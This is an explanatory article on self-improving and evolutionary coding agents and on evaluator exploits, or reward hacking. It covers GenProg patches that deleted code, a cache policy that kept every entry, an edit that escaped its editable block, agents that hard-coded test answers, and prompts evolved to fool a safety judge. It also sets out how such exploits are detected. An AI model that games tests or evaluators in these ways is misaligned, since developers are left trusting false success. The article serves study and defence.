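The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that scores well on coding tasks will also produce good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best result among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation for the Darwin Gödel Machine was only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect.

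Their system rates a parent by the percentage of tests that it and its descendants, taken together, have passed. Suppose every agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30 and its two children pass 20 each, while agent B passes 24 and its two children pass 33 each. A scores higher than B on its own, but A's family passes 39% of its tests and B's passes 50%, so the system ranks B higher.

This estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with later success. The correlations give more weight to agents with more tests, and without that weighting they are much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41. In a direct comparison with the same starting agent and 800 task attempts each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The clearer benefit was the reduction in computing time from 1,231 to 517 CPU-hours, partly because the new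 system runs more of its work in parallel. People designed the better selection rule, so the agents could not change anything that they couldn't change before.

Other successors change the information an edit can draw on. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), agents from separate lines share records of their changes, attempts and failures. The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a search modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers switched both searches to a stronger Claude model for the last third of the run, so the 14-point gap between them is better evidence that sharing helps than the 51-point rise from the reported starting score of 20.0%.

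*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds edits based on several tasks at once, or on how an agent from another line handled the same task. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), can change its own tools while working on a task. These methods are hard to rank by their published scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results between 50.0% and 78.3% on parts of SWE-bench, but the teams used different language models.

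The largest extension makes the improvement procedure itself editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that diagnoses a failure and proposes a change, and no agent can alter it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into one program that can rewrite both. They tested it on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs.

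| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Editable improvement procedure | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Improvement procedure fixed at its simple starting form | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The differences between the top two rows were not statistically significant, so the result is best read as matching the hand-made adaptation without the human work. The starting agent's zero on paper decisions exaggerates the contrast, because it failed by not putting its answers in the required format, and part of the improvement was learning to do so. Some evolved agents also kept a record of past scores and wrote notes for later generations without being told to.

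### One per cent of Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and Google used it to speed up Gemini's training by improving a set of kernels, small programs that multiply matrices on Google's AI chips. A kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile size. Google DeepMind reports that the kernels became 23% faster on average and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

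The two figures differ so much because the kernels do only part of the work. If a component takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the share of time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s).

A speedup of s = 1.23 cuts the kernels' running time by about 18.7%, so a total saving of 1% implies that these kernels took about 5.3% of the training time. Making them another 23% faster would save only another 0.8% of the original time, and even reducing their running time to zero would save no more than 5.3% in total.

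Saving 1% of a large training run can still be worth a lot of money, but it makes for a weak feedback loop. Google would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time, and would have to keep finding new parts to speed up. Faster training also doesn't improve AlphaEvolve until people use the saving to train a better model and put that model into AlphaEvolve.

### Do the improvements compound?

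Progress speeds up only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than the increasing difficulty slows it down. Suppose each change cuts the time needed to find another by 10%, but the next useful change is 20% harder to find. Each step then takes 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as long as the one before, and after ten steps the search is less than half as fast. If the next change is only 5% harder to find, the factor is 0.945, and after ten steps the search is about 1.8 times as fast. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies here measured both the speedup and the increase in difficulty.

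Benchmark scores can't settle the question because they can't exceed 100%. The Darwin Gödel Machine multiplied its SWE-bench score by 2.5, from 20% to 50%, and doing so again would require a score of 125%. A curve that flattens may only reflect the benchmark's upper limit.

A more informative test is whether later agents are better at making improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 51.3% of new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. The Hyperagents study tested this more directly by freezing improvement procedures that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, then giving them 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad-level maths problems. The median gain was 0.63, while the original procedure produced no gain. Moving only the improvement procedure to the new task gave 0.62, so the benefit didn't come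 from the task-solving code. This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving agents.

The same study gives much less support for lasting acceleration. When the procedures could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs with this head start reached 0.64 and runs without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier learning saved time, but the experiment didn't show that it led to a better final agent. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

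The fixed language model is one reason to expect diminishing returns. Better tools help a model use the abilities it has, and the easiest gains come when the original tools are poor. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also started from a stronger agent, one that already solved 53.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified, and reached 61.4% after 8,000 task attempts. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the model and the evaluator's feedback as outside resources, and argues that an agent can't get beyond what is computable with them by editing its own code. That limit could be very high, and doesn't determine how fast an agent can approach it.

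A fixed evaluator keeps scores comparable across generations and prevents a system from raising its score by making the test easier. But it stops giving useful guidance once the agents have learned to satisfy it, and further search may only fit its quirks. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four evolutionary frameworks and found that scores typically jumped and then stayed flat. When they rescored programs for coding contests on private tests, two of the frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems examined. These frameworks were evolving other programs, so the evidence about self-modifying agents is indirect.

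*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator evolve too. The system divides the search into periods and uses one evaluator to grade every agent within a period. Meanwhile, it tests possible replacements for that evaluator against fixed answers, such as grades given by people. A replacement takes over only if it does better on those answers, and the system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator.

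On a set of long software tasks, with GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, the best agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks. A similar search with fixed evaluation reached 75.0% and then stopped finding better agents. The agents still had to pass ordinary tests, and the evolving evaluator added a code reviewer's opinion.

The results were less clear for writing mathematical proofs, where no program could supply the right grade. An agent chosen to do well at both writing and grading proofs scored 3.73 out of 7, the same as with fixed evaluation. A longer search reached 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference could be due to chance. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a notice about the research, calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed. The reference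 answers and the rule for replacing an evaluator stayed fixed, so the agents could change how they were graded but not the standard a new grader had to meet.

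## Finding programs that score well and miss the purpose

Keeping an evaluator fixed doesn't remove its existing flaws. A candidate that earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted is called an evaluator exploit, or reward hack. Two examples are the mathematicians' program that redefined "length" and the self-editing agent that deleted the marks its checker relied on.

### Why selection favours exploits

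No part of an evolutionary search looks for flaws on purpose. Selection compares scores, and an exploit that outscores every genuine candidate wins every tournament it enters. Suppose that one of 1,000 candidates is an exploit, that each parent is the winner of a tournament of two, and that offspring are exact copies. Leaving luck aside, the exploit's share of the population after g generations is

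1 − 0.999^(2^g).

That is 40% after nine generations, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. In a real run, mutation would spoil some of the copies, but the intact ones would keep winning.

An exploit can spread even faster in a small population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system whose islands hold at most five programs each. Vesper takes 70% of its parents from the top fifth of an island, which is a single program when the island holds five. If that program contains an undetected exploit, it could be the parent of most new candidates on its island.

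Exploits also tend to be easy to reach. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts from researchers whose searches had surprised them, and observed that using a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result. For example, a program that returns nothing is easier to evolve than a correct sorting program, which needs several parts that work together.

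### Wrong goals, faulty measurements and missing tests

Several of these accounts involve the bug-repair system GenProg. Researchers tried it on a broken sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. The goal itself was wrong. The program would have passed even if the researchers had tested every possible input, because nobody had required the output to contain the original numbers.

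Another experiment had a sound goal but a faulty way of measuring it. The evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and to others in the population. Robert Feldt found a similar fault in 1997 while evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and its pilot. Some candidates braked so violently that the simulated force was too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the candidate got a perfect score.

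Even with a sound goal and an accurate measurement, a test can cover too few conditions. Charles Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to remove every mutation that made them copy faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs. After Ofria varied the inputs, some programs copied faster only part of the time, so they had a fair chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment.

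The remedy depends on the fault. More varied inputs made Ofria's test harder to pass, but no input exposes a program that always returns an empty list if the only rule is that the output must be in order. If candidates can delete the answer file, neither more inputs nor a better rule will protect it. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how varied exploits are but not how often they occur.

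### GenProg's 55 repairs

All three faults affected GenProg's best-known result. GenProg starts from a program that fails at least one test. Each candidate is a patch, a list of edits to that program. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one statement with another. A statement that only failing tests run is ten times as likely to be mutated as one that both failing and passing tests run. The score is the number of tests that the patched program passes, counting double those that the original failed. The search stops when a patch passes every test.

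Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tried this on 105 bugs in eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), they reported repairs for 55 of the bugs, at a total computing cost of $403.

Three years later, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure.

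| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Gave the right output on all the original tests | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Faulty measurement explains the drop from 414 to 110. For libtiff, a set of image-processing tools, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the tool finished without reporting an error, not the image it produced. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches, of which 137 gave wrong output on the tests. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and the evaluator ran it with the patched version of the language, so a patch could pass by breaking that script.

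The number fell from 110 to 5 because there were too few tests. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 patches were equivalent to deleting one piece of code or making the program leave a function early. Typically, the test that triggered the fault was the only one that used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made the test pass. One libtiff bug was a badly written check for numbers that are too large. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

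The goal was also wrong in some cases. Le Goues and colleagues had found the bugs by looking for versions of a program that passed tests an earlier version had failed. Qi and colleagues concluded that in 36 of the 105 cases the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no bug to repair.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to show how little the evolutionary search had contributed. Kali found patches that passed every test for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Some of them had also built rival repair systems, but for each patch they called incorrect, they provided a test that it fails.

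Qi and colleagues then corrected the evaluator, added these tests and reran GenProg on the cases where it had produced wrong patches. The first reruns produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After two more tests were added, GenProg produced no patches. They suggest two reasons. First, GenProg can only rearrange code that the program already contains, so it could build a correct patch for very few of these bugs. Second, most of the bugs had a single failing test, so the score couldn't show any progress between the original program and a finished repair.

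### Test-based repair since then

Coding agents repair software far better than GenProg did, but some wrong patches still pass the tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined three agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark ran only the test files that developers had changed when they fixed the original problem. When they ran all the developers' tests, Wang, Pradel and Liu found that 7.8% of these patches failed.

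They also had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the fix. Of the 77 such patches they inspected by hand, 22 were wrong, four were right and 51 were unclear. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

One of the wrong patches repeats GenProg's pattern. The mathematics library SymPy rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates, but only when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The human fix corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

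Agents often write their own tests and revise a patch until it passes them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, reports the effect of this practice in an experiment on 449 tasks.

| Model | Stage | Passed the visible tests | Of these, also passed withheld tests | Of these, failed withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 179 | 50 |
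| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 187 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 118 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 127 | 71 |

Revision added 22 apparent successes for each model, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's were false. So revision produced a few more good patches, though most of the gain the agent could see wasn't real. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

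Stronger tests have drawbacks too. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified. Its developers found that for 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the human fix, and they had to revise or remove those tests. A tool called Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches by checking for crashes and memory errors. When its developers built it into a repair system, the system correctly repaired only one more bug, which fits what happened when Qi and colleagues reran GenProg.

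### A cache policy that kept everything

An evolutionary coding agent produced one of the clearest recent exploits by deleting a few characters. While a language model reads a text, it stores data about each token (a word or part of a word) in the key-value cache. Long texts fill a lot of memory, so an eviction policy decides which entries to discard. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. In the final test, a policy had to discard 88% of the entries and was scored on how well the model could still answer questions about the text.

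Each candidate gives every token a score and returns the positions of the k best. Suppose six tokens score 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and k is 2. The function `argpartition` rearranges the positions, counted from 0, so that the best two come last, for example 2, 0, 5, 4, 3, 1. The suffix `[-k:]` then keeps only the last two, 3 and 1. In two of four runs, the language model dropped the suffix in an edit.

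```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # keeps the k best
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # keeps everything
```

Without the suffix, the list contains all six positions. The surrounding software used the list without checking it, so no entries were removed from the cache. Both policies scored 95.6, against 95.7 for a model with no compression. The evaluator measured the quality of the answers but didn't count the entries in the cache, a check that takes one line of code.

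```
assert len(kept_indices) == cache_budget
```

The scores were so close to the uncompressed score that Poudel and colleagues became suspicious and looked at which tokens the policies kept. They added the check, restored the suffix in both programs and reran the final test. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. An existing method, ChunkKV, scored 69.2 on the same test, and the best policy from the project's other searches scored 84.6.

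The evaluator now also checks that no position appears twice and that every position exists. A candidate that breaks either rule is marked invalid rather than getting a low score. Partial credit makes sense for a program that does part of a task, but these two programs had avoided the task.

The same trick reappeared in a run of 1,500 rounds whose evaluator still lacked the length check. In round 1,073 the leading candidate was a genuine policy that scored 90.7. By round 1,264 a new leader had reached 95.6, again by dropping the suffix. This time the suffix was in code outside the block the researchers had marked as editable. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't tell the language model about the markers, and the software applied edits anywhere in the file, so the markers didn't protect the suffix.

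### A trial run and an isolated evaluator

The easiest precaution is a short trial before the full search. Feldt's suspiciously good brakes appeared almost at once, so a trial would have revealed them. Whether a trial reveals an exploit depends on how common exploits are. In one set of Vesper's runs, 7.8% of candidates were exploits. If each new candidate independently had that chance, a trial of 20 would contain at least one exploit 80% of the time. If the rate were one in 1,000, a trial of 50 would contain one only 5% of the time. A short trial would not have reached round 1,264 of the cache search.

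Before the trial, a developer can also give the evaluator a few deliberately useless programs. For example, a policy that keeps every entry would have exposed the missing length check before the search began. AlphaEvolve automatically checks for loopholes using a list of known tricks, which Bäuerle and colleagues say its developers compiled from earlier failures.

As with self-editing agents, the developer should also keep the evaluator, the correct answers and the test records where no candidate can change them. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve the software around an agent, the model can read test results but can write only to its own files, and the scoring code runs where the model can't access it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve customers, recommends rejecting any candidate that uses risky functions, such as those that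 give access to the operating system. It also recommends checking that the code outside the editable block hasn't changed.

Isolation would have protected the deleted answer files and the PHP test script, and Google's check on fixed code would have caught the second cache exploit. The first cache exploit would have passed, because it changed only code it was allowed to change and returned its answer normally. Isolation also can't stop a candidate from finding the answers elsewhere. *Evo-Bench* treats searching the web for a benchmark's answers as a separate problem, since some of its tasks require web access.

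### Output rules and held-out tests

An evaluator can check that an answer obeys every rule before measuring its quality. For the cache policies, the rules concern the number and positions of the entries. For 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, the circles must stay inside the square without overlapping. Their total area is then at most 1, so their radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88, and any higher score must be an error. Such checks are exact and take little computation, but they cover only the rules that somebody thought to write down. Checking that points were well formed would not have caught the SymPy patch, for example, because the points it returned were well formed.

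Held-out tests catch programs that have fitted the cases used in the search. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that scored a perfect 100 on its 30 tasks, up from 46.7 for the original software, but the score turned out to be an artifact. In other runs, the researchers repeatedly found candidates that hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks. Such programs should do worse on new tasks. But new texts would not have exposed a policy that keeps the whole cache, because it does well on any text.

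In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well held-out tests and other methods detect exploits. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. The agents weren't part of an evolutionary search, so the study is better evidence about detection than about how often a search would produce exploits.

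Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. On inspection, seven were exploits, such as programs with the expected answers written into them. Three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones. Failing a held-out test is therefore a good reason to inspect a program, but a program that passes may still be a shortcut.

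Alarms for changes to the test files were less informative. Google's Gemini CLI agent set them off on several well-specified problems by deleting or editing a test file, but its program was correct each time.

### A second model that reads the code

Gabor and colleagues also gave language models the problem and the finished program, and asked them to judge whether the program was an exploit, a shortcut or a genuine attempt. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes, GPT-5 raised one false alarm, and the much older GPT-3.5 missed four cases. On the few problems whose tests rejected some correct answers, all seven judges made at least three mistakes, though it was often debatable what counted as an exploit.

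These results probably overstate how well the judges perform. People mainly checked programs that at least one method had flagged, so the figures would leave out any exploit that every method missed. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which model judges did much worse on larger bodies of code.

Vesper uses this method inside an evolutionary search. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code, and any candidate it judges to be an exploit can't become a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues tested the system on packing 26 circles, running each version twice with the same budget of model use. In half of the versions, agents could also consult a database of past attempts. For versions without a reviewer, the researchers discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best one.

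| Model that wrote the candidates | Past attempts available | Flagged as exploits | Best score with the reviewer | Best score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, which makes detection more necessary. The share of flagged candidates fits that conclusion, though it comes from two models and one problem. The scores don't show that the reviewer helped. Without it, GPT-5.2-codex produced exploits with scores above 10 billion, but discarding impossible scores afterwards left a result at least as good as the one with the reviewer. The reviewer also used part of the budget, so the search in the first row produced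 338 candidates with it and 452 without it. A reviewer should be more useful on problems where an exploit's score looks believable, which this experiment didn't test.

The search can also fool a model that judges candidates. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a project that evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers, with a second model scoring how unsafe each answer was. The search found strange prompts that led the second model to rate safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced it with a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to fool. Vesper's reviewer can only reject candidates, so fooling it doesn't raise a score, but any exploit it misses can still become a parent.

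### Looking into sudden jumps

People noticed several of these exploits because a score seemed too good to believe. Poudel and colleagues knew that a policy with 12% of the cache shouldn't match a model with all of it, and Feldt knew that braking a heavy bomber was hard. Before the search starts, a developer can write down the best known result and any theoretical limit. If a score approaches or passes either one in a single step, someone should read the program and check what it does on a few inputs.

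Sometimes people outside a project are the first to notice that its programs miss the purpose. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that used a language model and evolution to write faster programs for graphics chips, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the programs and found that they used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness test. Sakana AI acknowledged the flaw in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

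Inspecting jumps in score misses exploits that look like ordinary success. GenProg's designers expected a good patch to pass all the tests, so they had no reason to suspect one that did. Reading the code doesn't always reveal them either. Before the reanalysis, another group had asked programmers to work with some of GenProg's patches to test how easy the patched code was to maintain. The patches did well, and Qi and colleagues saw no sign that any of the programmers had thought the patches were wrong.

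## Judging how predictable an evolved program is

A program can be free of exploits and still surprise the people who use it. Judging its predictability involves three separate questions: which program a run will produce, how that program will behave on new inputs, and whether a person can explain why it works. Nobody could have predicted the 48 products that AlphaEvolve's search found for multiplying 4×4 matrices, but anyone can now check them exactly. Forsyth's rule for heart patients was easy to explain, yet nobody knew how well it would do on new patients.

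### Which program will a run produce?

In classical genetic programming, a developer can repeat a run exactly by restarting the random-number generator from the same value, as long as the scores aren't noisy. Runs that use a language model are harder to repeat, because the model usually answers the same prompt differently each time.

Pelleriti and colleagues measured how much the results differ. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains the programs, prompts and scores from 121 runs of 100 rounds each. These runs produced 10,672 different programs. They used five language models and four systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX. In GEPA, a model writes down lessons from earlier attempts, while EvoX changes its search strategy during the run. Of the 16 tasks, six were mathematical problems and ten came from programming contests.

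A companion tool, EvoReplay, can return to any point in a run and repeat the next step. The researchers chose 36 points where a run had found a new best program, and at each point sent the same prompt to a model ten times. Typically, all ten of the new programs ran and passed the evaluator's checks, but none was identical to the original. The median score was 0.76 times the original's. Results varied a lot between points. One step in a circle-packing run gave almost the same score again, while at another step the evaluator rejected half the new programs.

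Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the improvement is broadly reproducible even though the program isn't. Their figure of 0.76 is weaker evidence than that conclusion needs, because it compares the replay's total score with the original child's, not their gains over the parent. If the parent scored 0.90 and the original child scored 1.00, a replay that scores 0.76 is worse than the parent.

Each replay also started one step before the success. A new run would have to reach that point first. The final program was typically four edits from the seed program in the contests and six in the mathematical problems. If each of six steps had an even chance of going the same way, only one new run in 64 would follow the same path.

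Recent changes are a poor guide to later ones. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added had appeared in one of the program's ancestors and then disappeared, usually about five rounds earlier. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. In one case, the search replaced a setting of 0.99992 with 0.99988, then restored the old value, deleted it and restored it again. The 30% may overstate how much working code came back. According to the appendix, the count includes changes to comments and spacing, as well as lines that differ only in their numbers, although the main text describes the lines as identical.

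The general form of a program can settle much earlier than its exact text. To test this, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and asked a language model to pick up to eight constants in each. A standard tuning method then tried 24 combinations of values. This improved 22 of the programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from each one's whole run, and 13 did at least as well. In one run on the problem of placing points to avoid small triangles, the final score was 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of that run scored 0.886.

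In these cases, ordinary tuning could have done most of what the later rounds did. A developer who tunes a promising program early may therefore get an equally good result with a simpler history. Fifteen mathematical programs are too few to show how often this works, and tuning can overfit the evaluator just as evolution can.

Since a run is so hard to repeat, a developer should save the program itself. For example, in *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026), the researchers kept the specifications, programs and results from their search for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect quantum data from errors. By studying the codes that the search found, they arrived at an infinite family of codes and a proof that it works. The proof remains valid even if a second search finds something else.

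### How will it behave on new inputs?

A saved program gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, unless it uses random numbers or depends on timing. Its answers to new inputs are harder to predict. The contest problems in EvoTrace are a useful test of this because the search used only a public score, while the contest organiser, AtCoder, judges entries on private tests. The researchers compared the seed program with the final program on those private tests for 30 combinations of system and problem.

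| System | Problems | Improved | Got worse | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

So a better public score came with a worse private result as often as with a better one. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts three did. Six of the nine losses were small, at under 70 rating points, and the other three ranged from 489 to 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved their public scores.

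Passing a held-out test puts a likely upper limit on a program's failure rate. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 passes without a failure, a developer can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But a program that makes a million decisions a day could still fail on up to 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that future inputs will resemble the tests, and that nobody used the tests to choose the program.

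### The circuit that relied on its own chip

Even a wide range of test inputs can miss something that never changed during the search. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that can be rewired by changing bits in its memory. Candidate circuits could use a 10×10 corner of the chip's 64×64 cells, and 1,800 bits described each one. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

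The evaluator loaded each candidate onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. If vₜ is the output voltage added up over burst t, the score was

(1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of vₜ for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of vₜ for 10 kHz)|.

Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that only copied its input would score zero. Without this correction, the search got stuck on such circuits. Earlier experiments had also failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no partial credit.

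The population held 50 circuits, and the run took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100 the best circuit worked without visible errors, and Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, since Thompson could hold the others at constant values without affecting the result. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the circuit's output. The output of one was connected to nothing, yet holding it constant severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects.

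The circuit did well on new frequencies. It gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency Thompson tried from 4.5 kHz up, and a steady 0 volts from 1.6 kHz down. A held-out test with new tones would have made it look reliable.

But the circuit had evolved at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out briefly. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone had unwanted pulses.

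The best circuit's score fell by about 7% when it was moved to another corner of the same chip, and it also did worse on a different chip of the same type. In the new corner, another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could work in parallel, so the search would take no longer. Thompson continued this work in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Paul Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). In later experiments, circuits evolved on another kind of programmable chip had to work in several areas of the chip.

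Newer chips have also revived interest in the original experiment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes a successful replication on a different manufacturer's chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter examined how other evolved circuits respond to temperature changes and to being moved to a different part of a chip.

Ordinary software can depend on its surroundings in a similar way. Google scored AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule by timing it on real AI chips, so a rule that is fast on those chips might be slow on the next generation. The damage would be limited, because tile size affects how quickly the chip multiplies two matrices but not which calculation it performs.

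### Can a person explain why it works?

Google's data-centre scheduler is the best case for readable code. The evolved rule is seven lines long, and Google chose it over training a neural network with deep reinforcement learning. The rule performed better and, according to Google DeepMind, was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

A reader can work out a lot from the formula, −(c + m + m/c + c/m), without running it. Here c and m are the shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that a job would use. The last two terms add up to at least 2, with the minimum when c and m are equal, which is why the rule favors an even fit. Between two even fits, the emptier machine scores higher. A job that takes 10% of both resources gets −2.2, and one that takes 50% of both gets −3.

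The formula also divides by c and m, so it fails if a job requests no processor time or no memory. The rest of the scheduler may prevent such requests, but anyone who copies the rule has to check. Random tests might never include such a job.

Reading the formula doesn't show how much computing capacity it will save, because the savings depend on the mix of jobs and machines. A company with a different mix from Google's would need to test the formula again.

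Programs get harder to understand as they grow. The program that found the 48-multiplication method went from two adjustable settings to 13, and one of its new functions randomly replaces some of the weights with noise. A programmer can follow each of these changes but can't tell from the code which were necessary. To find out, someone would have to remove them one at a time and repeat the search.

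Even following the code becomes difficult when a program has a thousand lines or more. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a million routes through it. Careful readers can also miss errors, as the programmers who worked with GenProg's patches apparently did.

If engineers already understand the seed program, they may find it easier to start there and study the handful of edits that led to the result. This is more practical for the contest programs in EvoTrace, which typically stayed about as long as their seeds. But one edit can replace almost everything. In one mathematical run, a single edit turned a three-line placeholder into a program of more than 100 lines. Constants are another obstacle, because the mathematical programs typically ended with 70% more of them than their seeds, and nobody had chosen those numbers for a reason that a reader could look up.

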